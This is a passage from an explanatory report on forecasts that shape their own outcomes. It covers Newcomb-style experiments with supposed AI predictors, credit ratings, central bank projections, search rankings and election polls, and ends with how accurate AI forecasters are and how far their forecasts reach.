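Taking both boxes pays $1 more, whatever is in box B. But someone who sees their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted may take only box B, expecting it to be full. No AI actually predicted anything, so the results reflect only what participants thought about AI.

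| Study | Participants | Supposed source of the prediction | Share who took only box B or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | None (random wheel) | 26% |
| 1 | | AI | 41% |
| 2 | 601 | None (random generator) | 15.3% |
| 2 | | AI, without a chat | 45.0% |
| 2 | | AI, after a chat | 42.0% |
| 3 | 303 | None | 10.6% |
| 3 | | AI | 26.7% |
| 3 | | Human expert | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies combined, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only box B by 3.39. In the second study, some participants first had eight exchanges with a chatbot about their purchases and their attitude to risk. The chatbot was instructed to end by saying that it knew what they would do next. The conversation made no significant difference, so the label "AI" was enough to shift their choices.

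About 43% of participants in the AI conditions of the first two studies took only box B, which cost them money. If the AI always predicted that people would take only box B, those participants would get $3 instead of $4, and average earnings would be 10.7% lower than if everyone had taken both boxes. If it always predicted that people would take both, they would get nothing instead of $1, and average earnings would be 42.9% lower.

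The third study used hypothetical situations. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will pursue interviews elsewhere. The candidate must then accept or decline an interview with another company. Human experts' predictions had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions, so the influence isn't specific to AI.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy don't fully explain their choices. In the second study, they thought on average that it would be right about 62% of the time, but those who took one box had similar beliefs to those who took both. Even someone who treats their choice as evidence should take both boxes unless they think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, since 3p must exceed 1 + 3(1 − p) for taking only box B to be better, where p is the AI's accuracy.

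Some participants who took only box B said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. In Palacio-Vera's terms they were hermits, although they made the same choice as someone who believed in the AI. Credibility, which depends on how people act, can therefore differ from how accurate people say they think the predictor is.

### Did accuracy and trust rise together?

In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, 201 participants faced the same choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one box for 100 of them and two boxes for the other 101. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

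The increase came from the group in which the AI always predicted that participants would take both boxes. By the last round, 30.6% of that group took box B alone, so about 69% of the predictions were right. The other group showed no significant trend, and about half of its final predictions were right.

This supports the half of the loop in which people's responses make a predictor more accurate, but trust may not have been the cause. When the AI predicted that a participant would take both boxes, box B was always empty, so anyone who took only box B got nothing. Participants could have learned from their payoffs to take both boxes, without thinking about the AI. A comparison group with a random device that always left box B empty would have helped separate these explanations, but the fourth study didn't include one.

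The result also doesn't meet the strict definition of a self-fulfilling forecast, which requires that a different forecast would also have come true. Always predicting one box didn't become more accurate with repetition.

There is less support for the other half of the loop, in which correct predictions raise trust. Participants' average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6% while its actual accuracy rose, but this average combines two opposite trends. Naito and Shirado's regression implies that belief rose from about 56% to 60% in the group where accuracy increased and fell from about 59% to 54% in the other group. These changes are small, but they suggest that participants responded to the predictor's record.

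Misses didn't eliminate the AI's influence either. In the last round, 30.6% still took only box B, twice the share who did so with a random generator in the second study. Compared with the audience in the worked example, these participants gained little trust from hits and may have been slow to lose it after misses. The study had only five rounds, so it can't show how a longer record would affect them.

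### Central banks in laboratory economies

Central banks publish projections partly to guide people's expectations. *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections* (Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants earned money for accurately forecasting inflation and the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Their combined forecasts also determined what happened in the laboratory economy, so each participant had to anticipate the others' forecasts.

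Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen varied which projections participants saw from an automated central bank, and some participants saw none. The bank made its projections by assuming either that participants formed rational expectations, using everything they could know about how the economy worked, or that they formed adaptive ones, based on past results.

The accuracy of a central bank's projection can depend on how many people believe it. Suppose inflation will be 1% plus half of the rate people expect, and last year's rate was 4%. If everyone expects last year's rate to continue, inflation will be 3%. If everyone believes the bank's projection, the only accurate projection is 2%. If half of the people believe the bank and the rest expect 4%, the accurate projection is about 2.7%. A central bank therefore has to estimate its credibility to avoid an inaccurate projection, which would reduce that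 credibility.

In a similar laboratory economy, the central bank chose its inflation projections strategically to steer expectations, and participants relied heavily on them. Participants disagreed less about future inflation, and the bank's influence helped move inflation and output towards its target faster.

Participants may follow a central bank's projection because they expect others to follow it, even if they don't think the bank is especially well informed. *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* compares people who forecast in groups with people who forecast alone. Those who forecast alone, and had no need to anticipate anyone else, found the projections significantly less credible, which suggests that projections work mainly by coordinating people.

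In the same experiments, participants made larger forecast errors and found the central bank less credible when it published a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities instead of a single number. A forecaster who wants influence may therefore be tempted to sound more certain than the evidence supports.

### When a famous investor's forecast defeats itself

Levmore argues that even a trusted forecaster's success may not last. His main example is Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway outperformed the stock market over many years. If Buffett buys a company's shares at $30 each, the purchase might raise the price to $33, and imitators might raise it further, so his favourable view of the company comes true at first. But if the company's earnings disappoint, the price will eventually fall, and his reputation will suffer.

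A forecast can also defeat itself by changing how much money an industry has to invest. Private equity firms mostly invest in companies whose shares are not publicly traded. Suppose Buffett announces that he is avoiding private equity because it is overvalued. His followers withdraw their money, and the value of private equity firms falls, as he predicted. But the firms now have less to invest, so they choose only their best opportunities, and their rate of return rises.

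Suppose the firms have ten equally large opportunities, with returns of 20%, 18% and so on down to 2%. If they have enough money for all ten, the average return is 11%. If they have enough for only the best five, it is 16%. An audience that judges Buffett by the value of private equity firms would trust him more, while one that judges him by the industry's later returns would trust him less.

This is a plausible limit on the loop, but Levmore gives no evidence of how often it happens. He acknowledges it would be hard to measure because so many other things affect returns. He also expects investors to learn the pattern if it repeats, which would end the self-defeating effect. People are less likely to learn such a pattern from warnings about wars or disasters, because these events are too rare.

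The limit also depends on whether people blame the forecaster for a self-defeating forecast. In Levmore's classroom example, a teacher whose warning of failure leads a student to pass may lose credibility, even though the warning was reasonable. The teacher could instead say that the student will pass if they study for three hours a day. This forecast is less likely to defeat itself, but Levmore thinks a prediction of doom is more likely to make people act.

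### Testing forecasters in private

A forecaster's public record reflects both skill and influence on events, so Levmore proposes testing forecasters on unannounced predictions. The audience can't react to a prediction it hasn't heard, so the prediction can't fulfil or defeat itself. He adds that the test needs many trials, and that people must be sure the forecaster hasn't sent different predictions to different audiences.

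That last condition matters because a false record is easy to produce. A forecaster could write to 3,200 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and half that it will fall, then write again only to those who received the correct prediction. After five rounds, 100 people would have seen five correct forecasts. If they had started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the forecaster was skilled, and didn't know about the other letters, they would now put that chance at 68%.

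Private tests can correct such mistakes quickly. Suppose ten self-fulfilling forecasts have convinced an audience that an unskilled forecaster is 97.5% likely to be skilled. If the forecaster then makes ten sealed predictions and gets the expected five right, the audience's belief falls to about 19%.

Any system that rewards forecasters for their records risks rewarding influence as well as skill. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a global forecasting platform that would reward verified predictions with money or reputation and use the results to update how much weight each source receives. The paper lists self-fulfilling effects among the platform's risks. If the scores didn't separate skill from influence, the platform could give forecasters more weight simply because people had acted on their forecasts. Perdomo shows that a predictor can be accurate no matter how its predictions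 affect outcomes, so stricter accuracy tests alone wouldn't solve this problem.

However, a sealed prediction tests a different skill from a public one. In the earlier turnout example, a sealed prediction of 50% would be correct, but the only accurate public forecast is 60%. A forecaster could pass every sealed test and still lose credibility in public by failing to anticipate how people would react to the forecast.

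## Influence observed in credit ratings, central banks, polls and search engines

Outside the laboratory, it is easier to show that a forecast changed people's behaviour than to show that a different forecast would also have come true. To show influence, researchers need to compare people who saw the forecast with similar people who didn't. They also need a way to estimate what would have happened under a different forecast if they want to show that it would have come true. Even if several forecasts would have come true, the forecaster may not have known it, or may not have been free to choose among them.

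### Measuring influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let U be the people who deal with the firm and F the algorithms it could use. Let z(u) be what person u does under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) what they would do under an alternative f. The firm's performative power is then

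P = sup_{f∈F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u∈U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here dist is the difference between the two behaviours, E averages over chance, and sup selects the alternative that would change behaviour most.

Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, and 300 of them follow a traffic app. If a change of road counts as 1 and no change as 0, and some other forecast would make all 300 switch, P is 0.3. P can't exceed the influence weight w here, because drivers who don't hear the forecast or don't act on it stay on the same road. P measures changes by individuals, so if 150 drivers switched from each road to the other, P would still be 0.3 even though traffic would stay the same.

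Low performative power, like a small w, keeps all the accurate forecasts close together. High performative power doesn't guarantee several accurate forecasts, because the formula doesn't include accuracy. For example, a proportional audience with w = 0.9 responds strongly to any change in the forecast, but only one forecast is exactly accurate.

Hardt and colleagues use a model of automated decisions to show how competition affects this power. In the model, people spend money or effort changing something about themselves to get a favourable decision. For example, a video creator might make longer videos so that a platform recommends them. If a recommendation is worth €1,000 to the creator and the best alternative is worth €700, the creator will spend at most €300 to satisfy the platform. Better alternatives therefore reduce the platform's power. A monopolist has the most power, especially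 if it can set a separate rule for each person and so get each of them to spend as much as they are willing to.

If two firms offer identical services and people always choose the one with the easier requirement, each firm's power falls to zero. Competition pushes both firms down to the lowest requirement at which they don't lose money. If one then raised its requirement, people would switch to the other without needing to change anything about themselves. The model rules out lowering the requirement further, because the firm would lose money.

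Hardt and colleagues also consider a market where people choose among firms at random. With ten firms, each has a tenth of a monopolist's power, but if all ten change their algorithms together, they have as much power as a monopolist. Similarly, a reader with ten independent sources may depend little on any one of them, but ten sources that repeat the same forecast could influence the reader as much as an only source would.

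### Reordering search results

A search engine's ranking is partly a forecast, since it is meant to put the results people will want at the top. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the ranking itself affects what people click. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that chose at random how to arrange the results of each of their everyday searches and applied the arrangement before the page appeared. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024, almost all on Google.

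People clicked Google's top result in 43% of cases when it stayed in first place, and in 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Compared with leaving it first, moving it down two places lowered the click rate by 27 percentage points, or more than half. If the outcome is whether someone clicks the result that Google ranked first, Google's performative power is therefore at least 0.27. It could be higher, because the experiment covered only a few arrangements.

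The experiment also provides evidence of several self-consistent forecasts. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a ranking counts as a forecast of which result will be most popular, Google's own ranking came true, and so did the rankings that moved its second or third result to the top. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tested were close to performatively stable.

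Quality also affected clicks. Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there. The finding is an average over many kinds of search. Someone looking for their bank's website will probably click on it even if it is third.

An antitrust case suggests that a search engine may choose rankings for its own benefit. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. Google had demoted rival services, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. In the experiment, demoting the top result by one place, combined with adverts and shopping boxes, reduced its clicks by 66% among searches where such boxes normally appear. Google clearly chose among arrangements of results,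 but a firm promoting its own service has no reason to limit itself to rankings that would be accurate as forecasts.

### How a credit rating can make itself accurate

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to the oracle that forecasts share prices. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's publish grades that indicate how likely a borrower is to default, and lenders throughout the market use them. If an agency downgrades a company, lenders may think worse of it and charge more interest. Some investors may have to avoid its bonds, because since 1936 US regulations have barred various financial institutions from holding low-rated bonds. Loan contracts may contain rating triggers, which raise the interest rate or require early repayment after a downgrade. In a 2002 survey by Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having such triggers.

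Higher borrowing costs make default more likely. Suppose a company pays 5% interest with a high rating and 10% with a low one, and its chance of default is 5% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher. If a high rating means a chance of default below 20%, either rating would be accurate once issued. For an unknown analyst whose ratings don't affect the interest rate, only one rating would be accurate.

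*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) analyses this problem for a company rated by an agency that cares only about accuracy. The company's income varies over time, and its owners stop paying its debts if income falls too low. A lower rating raises the interest the company pays, so the owners default at a higher level of income. The agency then has to lower the rating again to keep it accurate, which raises the interest further.

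One can find the extreme equilibria by starting with the most generous possible ratings, working out when the owners would default, correcting the ratings to match, and repeating until nothing changes. This gives the "soft" equilibrium, with the highest ratings and the fewest defaults. The same procedure starting from the harshest possible ratings gives the "tough" equilibrium. If both starting points lead to the same ratings, there is only one equilibrium.

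The number of equilibria depends on the company's debts and income. If the interest rate doesn't depend on the rating, the agency can't affect defaults, and only one rating policy is accurate. The standard model, in which income grows at a random rate and changes in it are permanent, also has only one equilibrium. But one of Manso's examples, in which income tends to return to a normal level, has three. The expected losses from bankruptcy are close to zero in the soft equilibrium and about 10% of the company's value in the tough one, although the ratings are equally accurate in both.

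### Which accurate rating an agency chooses

A rating agency might not realise that it could choose among several accurate ratings. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained in a report that it typically didn't take rating triggers into account, because "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate, since a company with triggers is more likely to default than an otherwise identical company without them. In 2004, Standard & Poor's republished the report with a correction that ratings could reflect triggers, though it still saw circularity as a problem.

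Moody's decided in 2002 to test whether companies could survive if their rating triggers went off. Manso argues that such a test might lead an agency to choose the tough equilibrium unnecessarily. A company might fail because a low rating would bankrupt it, even though it would be safe with a high one. Manso proposes that each company pay the agency a small fee until the company defaults. An agency that cares mainly about accuracy, but also wants to keep receiving the fee, would then choose whichever accurate ratings lead to the fewest defaults. A larger fee could tempt it to inflate its ratings.

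Competition can prevent agencies from choosing between the soft and tough ratings. Suppose two agencies both give a company the soft rating, and its interest rate depends on the lower of the two. If one agency switches to the tough rating, the interest rate rises and the company becomes more likely to default, which makes the tough rating accurate and the soft one inaccurate. If the agencies compete on accuracy, both will therefore end up giving the tough rating. If the interest rate depends on the higher rating instead, both will end up giving the soft one. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

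A small change, such as a slight rise in interest rates, can also eliminate the soft equilibrium. The agency then has to lower the company's rating by several grades at once to remain accurate. A sudden downgrade therefore doesn't prove that the earlier rating was wrong.

### Investors who have to follow the rating

*Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) describes a rating as a "focal point" that helps investors settle on one of several equilibria. In a 2002 version by Boot and Milbourn, the rating contains no private information about the company. It coordinates investors because some of them, such as pension funds, are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds.

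Suppose a company borrows 100 to invest in one of two projects. The safe project returns 162 for certain, while the risky one has a 70% chance of returning 180 and otherwise returns nothing. Lenders who expect the company to choose the safe project ask for 100 back, and those who expect the risky one ask for about 143 to make up for possible default. If the company owes 100, it keeps 62 from the safe project and an average of 56 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project, as the lenders expected. If it owes 143, it keeps 19 from the safe project and an average of 26 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky project, again as the lenders expected.

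The two projects are equally attractive when the company owes 120. If the investors who must follow the rating provide more than about 53% of the loan, a "safe" rating keeps the total debt below 120 even if the other lenders expect the risky project. The company then chooses the safe project, and once the other lenders realize this, they ask for only 100 too. If those investors provide only 40% of the loan, the company's choice still depends on what the other lenders expect.

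The model thus has a threshold in reach and credibility, though the credibility comes from investment rules and doesn't require anyone to believe the rating. The agency can secure the better outcome, but it can't necessarily make a "risky" rating come true. After such a rating, the pension funds stay out and the remaining lenders have nothing to guide them, so they may settle on either expectation.

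Agencies also influence companies directly. An agency considering a downgrade often warns the company first, and the company can keep its rating by promising to improve its finances. After downgrading the telephone companies KPN and France Telecom, Moody's gave them 12 to 18 months to reduce their debts in line with their new ratings. If a company does what the agency asked and the rating proves accurate as a result, that accuracy is partly due to bargaining.

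### When a public rating adds outcomes

Carlson and Hale (2005), in *Courage to Capital*, study whether a rating agency can add equilibria that would not exist without it. In their model, a government can repay part of its debt, but investors must refinance the rest, and it defaults if too few of them do. Each investor has a private estimate of how much the government can repay. The condition for a single equilibrium is the same as Angeletos and Werning's, with the rating added to the public information. Private estimates must have a precision of at least

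(γ + α)²/(2π),

where γ is the precision of the public information that already exists and α is the precision of the rating.

Suppose private estimates have a precision of 1 and γ is 2. Without a rating, private estimates need a precision of 0.64 to guarantee a single equilibrium, so there is only one. A rating with a precision of 0.4 raises the requirement to 0.92, and there is still only one. A rating with a precision of 1 raises it to 1.43, so there can be several. If the rating is as precise as all the existing public information combined, it quadruples the precision that private estimates need.

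The effect depends on how precise investors think the rating is, whether or not they are right. More credibility can therefore turn one possible outcome into several, in line with the claim about influential forecasters. Losing credibility can have the opposite effect. Carlson and Hale suggest that if an agency fails to predict a crisis in one country, investors will also trust its information about other countries less, which would lower α there.

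But the agency doesn't necessarily control which outcome occurs. Its rating is a report on the government's finances, and investors could respond to the same rating by refinancing the debt or by refusing to. To choose between these outcomes, the agency would also have to influence what investors expect one another to do.

The extra outcomes might also disappear. In *Modelling the role of credit rating agencies*, Bannier and Tyrell (2005) find that a single equilibrium can return if the agency has aims besides its reputation for accuracy, such as keeping the companies it rates as customers. The same can happen if investors can choose how precise their own information is. More accurate ratings then give them more reason to improve their private estimates, which favours a single outcome.

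### What rating changes cause

The effect of a downgrade is hard to measure because agencies and investors respond to the same bad news. Carlson and Hale review research that found that publicly available economic data explain more than 90% of the variation in countries' credit ratings. Interest rates on government bonds usually start to rise before a downgrade, and downgrades follow financial crises more often than they precede them. Even so, several studies found that ratings affect interest rates beyond what the economic data explain. One also found that bad news about a country's rating raises borrowing costs in neighbouring countries.

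The best evidence comes from rating changes that had nothing to do with the borrower. Manso describes three:

- In April 1982, Moody's divided its grades more finely, so that an A became an A1, A2 or A3. Interest rates on the bonds moved in the direction of the new grades.
- US regulators began to recognise ratings from another agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Interest rates then fell for companies that Dominion had rated more highly than other agencies had.
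- In 2005, Lehman Brothers changed the rules for its bond indices, which automatically moved some bonds from the high-risk category to investment grade. Their prices rose more than expected.

The last two changes gave investors no new information about the companies, so they are good evidence that the ratings themselves influence lenders. The first change did reveal more of Moody's opinion. Boot and Milbourn report that this change affected the value of companies' debt and had the opposite effect on their shares, with no significant effect on the companies' total value.

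These studies show that ratings influence borrowing costs. To show that several ratings could have been accurate, a study would have to find that the same company would have survived with a high rating and defaulted with a low one. The Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s shows how difficult this is. Some economists argued that agencies made the crisis worse by downgrading countries too far, while another economist found that the new ratings matched the countries' economic condition. Both could be right if the downgrades helped cause the conditions that justified them.

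*Credit ratings and investments*, by Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, compared experimental markets with and without a rating agency. Ratings strongly affected which companies received money. When investment could affect a company's success, ratings did this mainly by changing what investors expected other investors to do, rather than what they thought of the company. An investor may therefore follow a rating that they think is too generous, much as a depositor may join a bank run without believing the rumour that started it. Inflated ratings tended to improve outcomes by helping investors coordinate.

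### Forecasts and promises from central banks

Central banks publish forecasts of inflation and growth, and some also forecast their own interest rates. In a 2015 paper, Paul Hubert found that central banks' inflation forecasts influenced those of private forecasters in all five countries he studied: Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and Japan. This is evidence that the forecasts affect expectations, but whether a different forecast would also have come true depends on how strongly inflation responds to those expectations. That is easier to establish in laboratory economies than in real ones.

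A central bank can also make its forecasts come true by changing its policy. Suppose inflation is heading for 3%, and the bank forecasts 2% and raises interest rates until inflation falls to that level. Its forecast would be accurate even if nobody had read it. A private forecaster who announced 2% to the same audience, but couldn't set interest rates, might well have been wrong. Measuring the effect of a central bank's forecast alone would require comparing different forecasts followed by the same policy.

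The difference between predicting a policy and choosing one is clearest when a central bank forecasts its own interest rate. If it says the rate will be 1% next year, it can set the rate at 1%. The bank could make any of several such forecasts come true, but it would be choosing among policies. Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues named the two kinds of statement in 2012. "Delphic" guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, predicts the economy and the policy likely to follow. "Odyssean" guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, commits the bank to a policy in advance.

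A central bank's forecast of low interest rates can have opposite effects depending on how people understand it. People may borrow and spend more if they think the bank has promised low rates, but spend less if they think it expects to need low rates because the economy will be weak. A forecast meant to encourage spending could therefore discourage it, even though everyone trusts the forecast.

### Election forecasts and turnout

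Before the 2016 US presidential election, statistical forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*. Such a forecast can make a close race look decided. If a candidate is expected to get 53% of the vote, and the forecast's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points, the candidate has an 84% chance of winning a majority, which readers may mistake for a huge lead.

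In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found in experiments that election forecasts that give win probabilities made people more certain of the result, confused many of them, and reduced turnout. The Pew Research Center reports that very high and very low win probabilities made participants less likely to vote in an economic game used to study voting. The effect on a real election may be smaller because many voters never see a forecast.

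A forecast may also make its predicted outcome less likely. *Projecting confidence* reports that coverage of forecasts tends to affect the leading candidate more. If the leader's supporters think victory is certain, more of them may stay home. A higher forecast would then lower the leader's chance of winning. As long as that chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises, only one forecast probability is accurate, however many people see it.

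Lower turnout doesn't usually change the winner, though. Suppose 530,000 people plan to vote for the leader and 470,000 for the rival. If a forecast keeps 5% of the leader's supporters at home and none of the rival's, the leader still wins by 33,500 votes. The leader would lose only if more than 11% stayed home. Except in a very close election, a forecast can therefore measurably lower turnout and still predict the winner correctly.

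Some of France's overseas territories used to vote after mainland exit polls had revealed the likely winner, until a reform moved their vote earlier. Rebecca Morton and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment in a 2015 paper. They estimated that knowing the exit polls reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

This is strong evidence of influence on individual voters, but the exit polls had almost no influence on who won nationally, because people on the mainland had already voted and the overseas territories had only a small share of the electorate. For the national result, w was close to zero, so only one forecast of the winner could have been accurate. If mainland voters had seen similar figures before voting, support for the expected winner might have grown enough for more than one forecast to come true.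 Lower turnout among that candidate's supporters would have reduced this effect.

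## How much reach and credibility AI forecasters have

During 2026, AI forecasters caught up with the best human forecasters. There is much less evidence that large numbers of people act on AI forecasts. If nobody acts on a forecaster's predictions, they can't influence the outcome, so even a perfect forecaster has only one accurate forecast to give.

### Accuracy in late 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. On August 20, 2026, a bot led the contest and AI held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks such results are more like exhibition matches than strict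 tests.

Metaculus also directly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, combining each team's forecasts into one. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question over the summer, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 50%, a lead of 0.26 points would mean the professionals gave it 50.13%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which would have meant 61%. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

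ForecastBench, a third comparison, gives 100 points to a forecaster who is always certain and right, and 50 to one who answers 50% every time. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for a typical superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record), 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. All four scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

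The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, describes these results cautiously in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes in *Not So Fast* that AI has caught up. It says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

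Forecasts of company earnings matter more to investors. Before a company reports its results, data firms publish the average of analysts' predictions, called the consensus, and the share price often moves sharply if the results differ from it. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) compared the consensus for 50 large companies with forecasts from an AI startup called Samaya. Samaya's forecasts were closer to the reported results for 40 of them. For example, it predicted revenue of $2.30 billion for the software company Palantir, while analysts expected $2.18 billion, and Palantir reported $2.31 billion.

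If Samaya and the analysts were equally skilled and the 50 results were independent, Samaya would win 40 or more about once in 84,000 tries. The results were probably not independent, since all 50 companies reported within two weeks of one another, but luck is still unlikely to explain the wins.

Samaya couldn't have made these forecasts come true, because the companies had already made that quarter's sales, so its influence weight on revenue was zero. Its influence on share prices could be much larger. If investors had expected Palantir to report $2.30 billion in revenue, the actual figure would have surprised them by 0.4% instead of 6%, and any rise in the share price would probably have come mostly before the announcement.

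### Predicting the effect of a forecast

An influential forecaster has to know how likely an event is if a particular forecast is published. AI has been weaker at conditional questions like this one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was gradually improving on such questions but was still behind top superforecasters.

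Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. In Alexander's example, the Democrats might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after their victory wouldn't show that they had damaged it. A bank with a published 90% chance of failure was probably in trouble before the forecast. Even if nine out of ten such banks fail, that doesn't show that a sound bank would fail after the same forecast.

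A forecaster can reduce this problem by considering more of the earlier circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to work through but feasible for AI. The Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test how well AI separates causes from coincidences. Researchers can reload the game from a saved position and replay it with one change. Nobody can replay a real bank run with a different forecast, so it is much harder to test whether an AI knows which other forecasts would have come true.

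AI forecasters, like human ones, have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single miss doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, but Alexander describes a pattern of underestimates that has continued for years.

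This weakness matters because automated forecasts could gain influence over AI policy early. Alexander says it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to persuade rationalists and effective altruists, two communities heavily involved in AI safety. A forecaster whom a few grantmakers trust may have almost no influence on national policy but a large influence on which research projects get money.

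### Who consults AI forecasters

Specialised services such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen usually take a general model like ChatGPT or Claude and guide it through a long research process. In a trial that Alexander (2026) describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch answered a question in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. A team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

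Low prices make a large audience possible, but little public data exists on how many people, firms or officials consult these services before they act. The clearest evidence comes from finance. Roberts reports that Samaya's clients include banks and hedge funds, and some startups trade on their own forecasts. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events.

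If that profit came from skill, few other traders can have known and believed the AI's forecasts. If many had, prices would already have matched the forecasts, leaving little profit to make. But trading on a forecast moves the price, and people who have never heard of the AI may then act on that price.

A forecaster with only a few customers can also have considerable reach if those customers control much of the outcome. For example, if a hedge fund provides 20% of the money a company needs to refinance its debt, a forecast sent only to that fund can influence 20% of the refinancing.

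General chatbots have over a billion users, but only some of them ask for any particular forecast. Suppose a bank has 100,000 depositors, 60,000 of them use the same chatbot, and 3% of those users ask it whether the bank is safe. The chatbot then reaches 1.8% of depositors. If a frightening headline leads half of the users to ask, its reach rises to 30%. A chatbot's reach can therefore grow quickly while people are deciding what to do.

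The answers these users receive are also improving. Alexander estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised services and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. This is more optimistic than the ForecastBench results, in which untuned language models still scored slightly below ordinary people.

De Neufville thinks forecasts have had limited use because decision makers can't tell from a bare probability why something is likely or what would change that. AI can easily answer such follow-up questions, which might lead more people to consult it and increase its influence on those who do.

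### Different systems, similar answers

If different AI services gave very different forecasts, their effects might partly cancel out. In Alexander's July trial, two services gave similar forecasts of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, after a group of philanthropists had started a project to end illnesses such as the common cold. FutureSearch's forecast was 7% and Preseen's was 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how one read the question.

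A single question can't show how often the services agree. Their answers may be similar because the evidence favours a low probability, as the human forecaster's answer suggests. Or the two services may have used similar sources and models, in which case they could also make the same mistakes.

The results from Metaculus give some reason to doubt that adding bots always adds independent evidence. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, while a team of the ten best bots was 0.26 points behind. If all the bots had been equally good and their errors unrelated, the larger team should have done better. Its poor score could be due to shared errors or to a large number of weak bots.

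The respiratory infection forecasts could also affect the project they are about. If donors read that the chance of success is 7% and withdraw their money, the chance will fall. If they read a more hopeful forecast and give more, the chance may rise, though probably not by enough to make a forecast of 80% accurate. Even if every donor consulted the same AI, there might be only one accurate forecast.

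### Do people follow AI more than human experts?

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that people give AI advice about as much weight as human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 participants to act as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They made a forecast, saw advice, and could then revise it.

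| Supposed source of the advice | Average weight on the advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| City's own AI system | 0.65 | 0.42–0.79 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.36–0.70 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37–0.71 |

A weight of 0.55 means that someone who first forecast 100 and then received advice of 200 would typically revise to 155. The intervals overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't show that people trusted one source more than another. Liu and Sinchaisri wrote all the advice beforehand, and every participant saw the sources in the same order, with different tasks for each, so differences between the tasks could have affected the weights.

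Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses their data and shows that people revised their beliefs similarly under both labels. AI also had no advantage over human experts in Naito and Shirado's hypothetical dilemmas.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment from spring 2024 in which participants chose a portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their choice. They followed the recommendations only in part, choosing which parts to use. Those who wrongly thought their own portfolio was better changed it as much as others did, but moved less toward the AI's recommendation. The experiment didn't compare AI with human advice, and AI has improved greatly since then.

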